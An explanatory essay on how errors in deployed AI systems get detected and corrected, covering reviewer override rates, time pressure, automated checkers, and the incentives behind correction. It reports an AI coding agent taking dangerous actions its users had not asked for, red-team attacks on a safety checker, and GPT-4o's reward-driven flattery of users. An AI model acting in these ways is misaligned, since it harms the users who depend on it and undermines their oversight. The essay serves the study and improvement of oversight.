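# AI Oversight and Correction Under Deployment Pressure, Incentives and Institutional Self-Protection

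## What must happen before an error in a deployed AI system is corrected?

Human oversight of an AI system is any arrangement in which people, or tools acting for them, watch the system and can intervene. Examples include a radiologist checking a scan-reading program's findings and a clerk signing off automated benefit decisions. Some laws, including the European Union's AI Act, require human oversight for high-risk uses. Correction means changing a system, its use or its effects because something turned out to be wrong. An organisation can oversee a system closely and still correct very little, because noticing a fault is only the first step in fixing it.

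A hypothetical benefits office buys software to find overpayments. The software compares the earnings claimants declare for each month with their tax records. When the two differ, it flags the claimant, and their benefits stop until a clerk clears the flag. Some claimants are paid every four weeks instead of monthly. Once a year they are paid twice in one month, the software treats the extra pay as undeclared income, and people who have done nothing wrong lose their rent money.

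### The six steps from error to repair

The correction pathway for an error has six steps: detecting, interpreting, escalating, deciding, acting and verifying. It can fail at any of them.

Detection means that somebody notices a wrong flag. It fails if clerks clear or confirm flags without opening the payslips, or if the file contains no evidence of the error. Chohlas-Wood (2026) explains in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* that, for SNAP, the US food-assistance programme, software could spot a wage that a caseworker mistyped, because the payslip is in the file, but not income from a job the applicant never mentioned.

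Interpreting a wrong flag means working out what caused it. A clerk may blame a confused claimant and clear the flag. Because that claimant gets her money, the misinterpretation is easy to miss, and the software keeps flagging everyone else whose employer pays every four weeks.

Escalation passes the warning to someone with more authority or expertise. In the invented office, it fails when the clerk tells a supervisor who has no say over the software, or tells nobody because the supervisor judges staff by how many cases they clear. Someone with the authority to pause or change the system must then decide what to do. A reasoned decision to leave the software running can be sound. This step fails when the warning sits in an inbox or the person asks for more data a third time instead of deciding.

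Acting on a good decision can fail, for instance because the supplier ships changes only twice a year and no clerk remembers the paper procedure. It can also stop halfway, with the software fixed but the suspended rent still unpaid. Verifying means checking afterwards that the correction worked. Without this check, engineers can close the ticket after a patch that handles this spring's double month but misses the one in October.

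*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which overseers monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring works only if the relevant cues reach the overseers, who must then notice them and read them correctly. Intervention requires overseers with the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible at the time. In this loop, escalation is a message from one layer of oversight to another, and verification is the next round of monitoring. Counting both as separate steps makes sense for large organisations, where the person who sees a fault is often not the one who can fix it, and where the next round of monitoring may never look at the old fault.

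### What the chain adds up to

Suppose the benefits office has the chances below of getting through each step. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Chance of success, given that all earlier steps succeeded | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Interpreting | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Escalating | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Deciding | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Acting | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Verifying | 0.90 | 0.34 |

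Only about 34% of the office's errors reach a verified repair, even though none of these figures looks alarming alone. Multiplying the figures does not assume that the steps are independent. Clear evidence may make an error easier both to detect and to escalate, but the escalation figure already reflects this because it covers only errors that staff have detected and understood.

If the office spends extra money on detection and raises the probability of success at that step from 0.9 to 0.99, it eliminates nine in ten of the misses there, and the overall rate rises from 34% to 38%. If it raises the deciding step from 0.7 to 0.9 instead, the overall rate rises to 44%. Improving a step from p to q multiplies the overall rate by q/p, so a gain of the same number of percentage points raises the rate most at the weakest step. Even perfect detection would leave the overall rate at 38%, because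 only about 38% of detected errors get through the later steps.

The calculation assumes the other five figures stay the same, which may not happen in a real office. If the better detector works by raising many more alerts, the overloaded clerks might interpret only 70% of real errors correctly, down from 80%. The overall rate would then be 33%, slightly worse than before the purchase. The calculation also leaves out price, and a better detector may be cheap while a manager who makes decisions may be hard to find.

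Chohlas-Wood's simulation has a similar but shorter chain of steps. It assumes that an AI tool flags 80% of the errors visible in a case file, and that a reviewer who checks a genuine flag gets the error corrected 80% of the time. If every flag is checked, 64% of the visible errors are corrected. If a third of all errors left no trace in the file (an invented share), about 43% of all errors would be corrected. In the version that combines AI flags with a statistical risk score, reviewers later search the cases that drew no flags, so a missed error can get another chance. Flagged cases aren't searched again, so a failed correction is worse than a missed flag. The percentages are assumptions rather than measurements of working offices, but the structure is realistic, and many of the errors left uncorrected are ones the tool had flagged.

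### Whether anyone can change practice

*Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) defines "authoritative corrigibility" as an institution's capacity to connect a substantiated challenge to a decision that can change practice. AI researchers generally use "corrigibility" for a system's readiness to accept correction, but Tran applies it to the institution around the system. This capacity requires a route for recording the evidence, access to a responsible authority, a reasoned response that others can review, and the practical power to carry out that response.

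An advisory panel can raise awareness of errors without getting them corrected if its findings never reach the people who control contracts or deployment. In Britain, for example, the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that Ofqual's External Advisory Group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

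Tran also imagines two hospitals that fail to correct an error. The first has a committee that can order a system's suspension, but no safe way to run the service without it, so the hospital fails at the acting step of the pathway. The second could switch systems easily, but nobody there has a duty to consider a challenge, so it fails at the deciding step. A remedy for one hospital would not help the other.

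Tran notes that an institution can have the capacity without having used it, since no incident may have called for it. Tran also notes that a cancelled system proves little by itself, because the reason may have been a budget cut rather than a warning. Stronger evidence would trace a particular concern to an identified decision-maker and, where warranted, to a change. Tran's concept is a proposal that grew out of a literature review, and nobody has yet measured it across institutions. It also applies only once someone has substantiated a challenge, so it takes detection and interpretation for granted. Tran does warn that where evidence never enters the decision record, apparent success may consist of "systematic false negatives", which are errors that the institution counts as correct results.

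### Formal oversight, effective oversight and the override rate

An office whose procedures manual includes all six steps has formal oversight, which exists in rules and job descriptions whether or not it changes anything. Oversight is effective when it changes outcomes in the cases where the system is wrong. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they warn that the mere presence of overseers can create an illusion of control.

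Oversight can stop being effective while its formal procedures continue, with few outward signs. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more cases than they can examine, they keep approving cases and reporting throughput as before, so the institution appears to function from outside. The reviewers themselves may not know that their oversight has become ineffective. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how vigilant people feel and how busy they look from whether they find the fault.

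The design of the overseer's job can also make oversight nominal from the start. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) distinguish a person who can only let a system proceed or halt it from one whose answers shape the result. They also report four conditions for effective oversight from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues: the overseer understands the system, has the self-control to act on their own judgment, has the power to intervene, and has intentions that fit the role. A halt button gives the overseer at most part of the power to intervene and does not meet the other three conditions.

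The most readily available statistic about reviewers is the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that they reject or change. A low rate is hard to read. The system may be right nearly all the time, or the reviewers may not be looking. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the catch rate (the share of those errors that reviewers stop), and f the share of correct outputs that they reject by mistake. Then

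override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

The override rate alone doesn't measure how many errors a system made or what share of them reviewers caught. Suppose reviewers override 100 decisions out of 10,000. If the system made 100 errors and reviewers stopped exactly those, their catch rate is 100%. If it made 1,000 errors and they stopped 100, their catch rate is 10%, and 900 people bear the consequences. The override rate is 1% in both cases, and it would still be 1% if all 100 overridden decisions had been correct.

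Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks had the final say, but according to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's article *Poland*, they overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The low rate probably didn't reflect agreement, since in the government's own evaluation 44% of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. Clerks mostly lacked the time to consider cases in detail, and they feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned a decision. According to the EDPS, some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) likewise finds that policy, organisation, professional factors and technology shaped what frontline staff could do,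 whereas earlier research had concentrated on the limits of human cognition.

Correction came through other institutions. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which ruled against it in 2018 on the rather formal ground that parliament, not the government, should have set the scope of the data. The government then moved to abolish the system. The override figure doesn't show how many profiles were wrong, so the share of errors the clerks caught remains unknown.

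The same caution applies to VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. EDPS says this raises the question of whether officers use their own judgment, but acknowledges that the high rate may reflect trust in the tool. That rate could be excellent if most of the recommendations officers reject are wrong.

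### Measures that do inform

Measuring a catch rate requires errors that somebody already knows about, and one way to get them is to plant them. In X-ray screening, a technique called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed each one. The benefits office could do the same with made-up claimants. The measured rate is only as accurate as the planted errors are realistic, and it doesn't show what the manager does once an error is reported.

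Another way to find errors is to recheck a random sample of decisions thoroughly. State auditors do this every month for SNAP, re-examining case files and interviewing recipients again, which finds errors that no reviewer flagged. But as the EDPS points out, such sampling looks at decisions after they have taken effect, and people outside the sample benefit only if someone uses the findings to fix the system.

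Time to correction depends heavily on when the count starts and ends. Suppose benefits software begins misreading pay on 1 March, a clerk opens a ticket on 2 May, engineers install a fix on 1 July, and the last claimant gets her arrears on 15 August. The office can truthfully report a repair in 60 days, although 167 days passed between the first error and the last repayment. The longer figure tracks the harm better, since a fault that wrongly stops payment for 40 people a week will have affected about 700 of them by the time engineers install the fix.

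The clearest measure of correction is whether the outcome changed, but it is also the easiest to skip. A reviewer can mark a flag as wrong, and the office can log the override, while the payment stays suspended because another database never received the update. This failure would not show up in counts of reviews, overrides or closed tickets, but it would be found by checking whether the claimant got the right amount.

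### Why published cases mislead about how often correction works

Few organisations publish any of these measures, so much of the evidence about oversight comes from individual cases. The cases that become public are mostly failures, because those are what investigators and journalists write up. When a clerk catches a fault and gets it fixed within days, the only record may be an entry in a log.

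The distortion can be large. The invented office corrects about 34% of its errors. If it had 1,000 errors, and 2% of the corrected ones and 20% of the uncorrected ones became public, the public would see about 7 successes and 131 failures. Anyone working from those cases would conclude that correction succeeds one time in twenty. Published cases are also biased in the other direction, because an error that nobody detects produces no case. They therefore provide much more evidence about warnings that someone ignored than about faults that no one saw.

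*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that an incident is counted in a database only if someone detects it, attributes it to AI, records it and discloses it, and the database then captures it and classes it as in scope. Raw counts therefore depend on how readily people report incidents, how much AI is used, and how often its use causes harm. The paper's search of one database for chatbot conversations that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, found 2 entries for 2024, with an estimated 2 instances of harm. For 2025 it found 12 entries, with an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances. Only six of the 12 entries were individual cases. The others were safety tests and composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase therefore does not show that a given conversation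 became more dangerous.

A registry of incidents involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools, has the same problem. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collected 487 public records, of which 184 (38%) involved real harm. That share mostly reflects where the records came from. Real harm occurred in 5 of the 285 records that came from researchers' demonstrations or responsible disclosure of vulnerabilities, and in 179 of the other 202. Kumar and colleagues state that the registry cannot be used to calculate failure rates or show whether controls work, because it has no count of the agents that ran without incident and organisations seldom report when a control works.

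*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies organisations' responses to AI incidents from 9,705 news articles, so it covers only responses that the press could see. A documented case can show in detail how a warning got lost between two people or teams, but not how often this happens. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends measuring frequency through tests with known error rates, or logs of near misses that someone caught before the system's action took effect. Aviation has a mature confidential system for reporting near misses. The reporting systems in healthcare AI and content moderation are less standardised, and much of the data that would show how often warnings get lost is in the private audit files of the organisations that run the AI systems.

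## Do human reviewers catch errors when they have little time and many cases?

### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, published the results of a test of how often people catch a planted error. The test used Claude Code, a program in which Claude writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, Claude asks permission before it runs commands or changes files. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated checker that screens actions before they run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

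Testers did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue or habit probably explains some of the fall, but testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rest breaks alone would leave most of the problem unsolved. Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw a dangerous command late or whether the timing was random, and the fall may partly reflect differences between people who click through 50 prompts and people who don't.

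The testers' 13.6% is not a reliable estimate of the catch rate of working engineers. Testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk, and an engineer guarding a live database might read more closely. The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic was also testing its own product in the month it made auto mode the default for many customers. But these limitations would have to matter a great deal to rank the testers above the checker. The checker blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only 6 that the checker let through.

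Research on other tasks doesn't settle whether experts would do better. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that many studies reported automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, while others found little or none. Results were also mixed on whether experts in a field show it.

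In real use, Anthropic's users approve 97% of permission prompts, which the company takes as a sign that many click without reading. Like any override rate, the 3% refusal rate doesn't show how many dangerous commands users caught. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

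The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before starting a task, which shows that they read some requests and argue with them. But users often reject a plan because they want something else, so the figure isn't evidence that they spot danger better in plans. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, when the user has an opinion about it, whereas a permission prompt interrupts other work and is often hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains.

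People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where the prompts were clearer. Participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain words, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The 34 people who reviewed each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreach. The plain language may have helped, but so may the short session and the frequency of bad actions, since people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones. Yan's category of overreach is also looser than Anthropic's. It includes an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 approved and many travellers would welcome.

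Care in one kind of review doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% against 43%). Developers who inspected line-by-line changes were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without close review. The developers reported their own habits and weren't a representative sample.

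People can also oversee an agent by interrupting it, rather than approving each action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's usage data showing that experienced users approve actions automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may previously have approved each action without really checking it, and may now actually monitor the agent's work and interrupt when needed.

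### What time pressure changes

Experiments that vary the time available suggest that people rely on a machine more when rushed, although the results are mixed. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts worked alone first and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. A ten-second countdown ran for half of the images in each round. The researchers counted a case as automation bias when an expert's first estimate was on the correct side of a 25% threshold used in DNA testing, but the second was on the wrong side after the expert saw a wrong AI estimate.

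This happened in 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or about 7%, and equally often with and without the countdown (19 of 280 each). The risk when the AI is wrong is higher than 7%, because the 560 estimates include images on which the AI was right or the expert was wrong from the start. The AI also led experts to correct 29 wrong judgments and improved their accuracy overall.

Time pressure seemed to make the mistakes bigger, but the difference could easily be chance. In the automation-bias cases, the average distance from the true value rose from 19 to 28 percentage points, with 19 cases each with and without time pressure and a wide spread in both groups. There is firmer evidence that experts moved further towards the AI's figure under the countdown. Across all estimates, the average weight they gave it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means adopting it completely. Rosbach and colleagues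 acknowledge that pressure in a real laboratory comes from the volume of cases rather than an on-screen clock.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. Participants decided whether the two photographs showed the same person, saw the answer from a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and then gave a final answer. The system improved accuracy most when participants had the least time. But accuracy fell when the system was wrong, and on average people using the system did worse than the system alone. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, found a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant.

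Rosbach and colleagues also cite work by Rieger and Manzey (2022) as an example of people relying less on automation when time was critical. The main lesson of those experiments, which used X-rays of luggage, is that the aid protected people from the effects of time pressure only when its advice came after they had looked for themselves. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) similarly reports that people under time pressure relied too heavily on advice that came first, an effect that did not appear among participants who had more time. A supervisor who wants an independent check would therefore do better to hide the machine's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own, although this takes more time, which the supervisor is usually trying to save.

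Time pressure also directly reduces reviewers' accuracy. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4% under low time pressure to 83.7% under high time pressure. Most of the drop came from missed targets, which rose by 9.4 percentage points, while false alarms rose by 4.0.

Even without a deadline, the effort of making corrections can affect how many errors reviewers catch. In a randomised trial reported in *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of the workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. That half marked fewer figures as wrong and missed more errors than the other half. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the trial as evidence that people correct an AI less when correcting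 takes work.

The effect was weak, however, and they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. The kind of error did matter. Workers caught 82% of spelling mistakes and swapped digits, but only 31% of errors they could recognize only by understanding the reporting rules. More motivation or time would do little to help a reviewer who doesn't know what a wrong answer looks like.

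Training reviewers simply to distrust the machine would also be a mistake. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point on an identification task. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% among the public and 3.9% among cadets. In both groups, rejecting correct advice was more common than following incorrect advice.

### Green's case against relying on the human reviewer

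Many governments let officials use algorithms on condition that a person can overrule the output. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that they protect the public only if reviewers can tell good outputs from bad ones. Most of the research Green reviews suggests that people can't do this reliably. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically to detain people the algorithm would have released. Neither explanations of the algorithm's reasoning nor instructions to verify its output have reliably helped.

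Green then argues that an ineffective safeguard itself does harm, because it makes a faulty tool look acceptable and shifts blame to front-line staff. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, and the technology companies blamed how police had used the match. Green puts more responsibility on the leaders and vendors who had chosen a system that, by the chief's account, was wrong 96% of the time.

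A weak reviewer may be better than none, since even Anthropic's testers stopped some commands. For Green, this depends on what the agency would have done without a reviewer. If it would have refused to use the algorithm, and the reviewer adds little, then its reason for using the algorithm no longer holds. The argument is weaker where the alternative is the same software with nobody watching, as with a coding agent whose user switches off the prompts. The share of bad actions that people stopped also ranged from 13.6% in Anthropic's study to nearly 60% in Yan's, which is too varied to support a flat claim that people can't do the job. That variation supports Green's practical demand that an agency show that its own reviewers catch errors before it relies on them.

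### When the organisation sets the pace

Outside the laboratory, someone usually decides how long a review may take. That decision limits the catch rate whatever the reviewer's skill:

share of cases properly checked ≤ average time per case ÷ time a proper check takes

If a proper check takes two minutes and reviewers spend an average of 1.2 seconds per case, they can properly check at most 1% of cases. The outcome of the other 99% depends on the machine's output and at most a glance from a reviewer.

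The investigative news organisation ProPublica reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the code for each procedure with a list of diagnoses that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed off the mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the process speeds up payment for routine procedures and does not deny anyone care, because the review follows treatment, but patients can still receive the bill. Fast sign-off may be harmless if the software is nearly always right, though the doctor's signature then adds almost nothing. Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a case would not find out if the software were often wrong. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed.

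In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Israel's army had used a system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the person was a man, even though the system had been wrong in roughly 10% of cases in an internal sample. If that account is accurate, what officers checked mattered as much as how long they spent, because an officer who checks only that a target is male will approve every man the system has wrongly marked, however alert the officer is.

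The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't test either account without the army's records of individual decisions.

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to assess risk in domestic-violence cases. The pressure on officers to accept its score seems to come more from the score being the default than from a lack of time. They accept it in about 95% of cases and have to justify any departure from it. In July 2024 the New York Times reported on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The tool had rated 55 of the women at low or negligible risk.

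That alarming number doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong. Large numbers of women receive low scores, so even a good tool would give low scores to some who are later killed, and the count leaves out high scores that led to protection. It also doesn't show whether the officers had evidence that should have made them raise the score. Spain's interior ministry presents the score as support for officers, who make the final decision. The ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in early 2025. Whether officers catch more errors with the new version depends on what they know about a case apart from the score.

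### The screeners who overrode faulty scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline screeners decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. Software gives them a score from 1 to 20 for the likelihood that the authorities will later remove the child from home. A technical fault made the software show some wrong scores, which allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) to test whether screeners noticed. The researchers found that screeners were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score misstated the risk, even where overriding it needed a supervisor's approval. Screeners' decisions had changed after the county introduced the software, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

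Green mentions this result as an exception to the general pattern. The county says the tool does not dictate decisions and cites staff discretion as a safeguard. Later work gives the county's view some support. Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the rates at which the county investigated reports about Black and white children, compared with a 9-point gap in the screeners' actual decisions.

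These screeners differed from Cigna's doctors and Anthropic's testers in several ways. They had information besides the score, including the caller's account and the family's records, so a wrong score could contradict something they already knew. Judging the report was their main task, whereas a permission prompt interrupts a developer who is trying to do something else. They also worked on real cases in a field they knew. Some overrides required a supervisor's approval, but screeners still made them, which suggests that a little extra effort deters reviewers less when they have a reason to disagree.

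Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so we can't tell which mattered most. The study also covers only one county and one accidental fault. Discretion can make decisions worse in other settings, as Green's evidence on judges shows. An override also affects only one call. Later families still get wrong scores until someone traces the error to the software and fixes it.

### Handing the review to a machine

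If people can't keep up with the volume, software could do the routine checks. On Anthropic's planted commands, an automated checker did far better than human testers, and keeping a person as a second check would have added little. Testers refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands the checker let through. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the planted commands, compared with 89.0% for the checker alone.

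The checker does less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions Claude attempted in employees' sessions while trying too eagerly to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks Claude to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it omits harm that nobody noticed.

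A good filter could still make the remaining human work easier. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous (an invented figure). A checker that misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, the rate Anthropic measured on its employees' traffic, would stop about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. Reviewers would have time to read these 48 cases, of which one in six is dangerous, instead of facing 10,000 cases of which one in a thousand is. The other two dangerous actions would run without review.

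Yan's experiment gives reason to doubt that people will use the extra time well. In one version, a model approved routine actions and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven overreaching actions, and participants approved 46% of them, no better than the 40% approved by people who had to judge every action. Referral alone did not make participants careful, but a clearer warning might have worked better, since the prompts described each action neutrally and did not explain why the model had referred it. Claude Code also returns some decisions to the user, going back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

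Automation can spread a failure further than one tired developer approving a bad command, because a blind spot in a shared checker affects everyone who relies on it, and an attacker can search for it. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode with synthetic dangerous actions, and the checker's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Attackers can also target human reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

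Automated review therefore takes over much of the checking that people do badly, while people set its rules, measure what it misses and judge the highest-stakes cases. Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Anthropic's study can't show how well users would do this, because none of the 1,053 testers had a live system to protect.

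## What happens when fixing a system would cost money or users?

Repairing a fault that a reviewer has found can pull engineers off other work, take a product offline, or drive customers to a competitor. Even a well-meaning organisation has to decide how likely a harm must be before preventing it is worth the expense.

### A rule for deciding when to act

The simplest rule compares the expected harm with the cost of preventing it. Let p be the probability that a system will cause some harm, H the size of that harm, and C the cost of intervening. Intervention pays when

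p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

Suppose a fault could do $100 million of harm, and switching off the feature would prevent it at a cost of $2 million. Society should act once the probability passes 2%. A firm that would bear only a tenth of the harm compares the same $2 million with $10 million, so it waits until the probability passes 20%. In general, a firm that bears a share s of the harm acts when

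p > C ÷ (s × H)

If the firm's share is below 2%, it loses money by acting even when the harm is certain.

In practice, the gap between 2% and 20% means a delay. Odds of 1 to 49 must rise about twelvefold to reach 1 to 4. If complaints doubled the odds every week, the firm would act between three and four weeks later than society would want.

Liability raises the share of the harm that the firm bears. If a court would make the firm pay in full three times in ten, the firm would expect to bear 30% of the harm, and its threshold for acting would be about 7%. The share falls again if victims never learn what caused their loss or can't afford a lawyer. Reputation also raises the share when customers can see the fault and go elsewhere. But it can make correction more expensive, because a recall publicizes a fault that people might never have noticed. If the announcement cost the firm another $3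 million in sales, its threshold would rise from 20% to 50%.

The rule assumes that intervening prevents all of the harm and that somebody can roughly estimate that harm. It also counts only the firm's losses, although customers may lose a feature they depend on. A firm that ignores their loss may intervene too readily.

### How OpenAI launched and withdrew a flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and the new version was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

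OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the model's memory and how current its information was. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

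In the usual checks that followed, the new version generally did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small share of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI considered holding the update back on their word alone, but launched it because the trial users had responded well.

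The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes a clearer warning. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. But three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If they are right, the people who approved the launch had been warned about sycophancy, and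 the correction process failed when they decided to launch anyway.

The decision rule makes the launch hard to defend on either account. The previous version was already in service, so a few more weeks of testing would probably have done little harm compared with a fault reaching the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. Even a fairly small chance that the testers were right should have been enough to justify the delay. OpenAI would have given up growth by waiting. According to four employees, trial users were more likely to come back to the new version daily, and the return rate had become an important measure at the company.

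### Why user ratings could not reveal the fault

Approval ratings can reveal faults that annoy people, but flattery raises the ratings because many people like it. Collecting more data doesn't fix this. Suppose, for example, that 55% of users prefer the more flattering of two versions. A trial with 1,000 people would estimate that share to within about 3 percentage points, and a trial with a million to within about 0.1. The larger trial would only make the company more confident about launching the worse version.

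The trial wasn't an independent check either, because OpenAI had trained the update on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, to judge it. Training that raises ratings will tend to raise them in the trial too, whether the answers have become more useful or merely more agreeable.

Counting how often people return has a similar weakness. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used the chatbot more. Either way, more daily visits don't show that a company's users are doing well.

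A test for sycophancy needs a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. A tester can state something false and see whether the model agrees, or ask the same factual question twice, stating a different opinion each time. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic built an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

Users exposed the fault once everyone had the update. Many mocked it by posting absurd examples, including one in which the chatbot described a café serving soggy cereal as having potential. These posts probably revealed what ratings had missed because they let people compare answers. Someone whose business idea is praised may believe the praise until they see a stranger's obviously terrible idea get the same response.

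### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality flaws as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings even when A/B tests looked good, and to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process.

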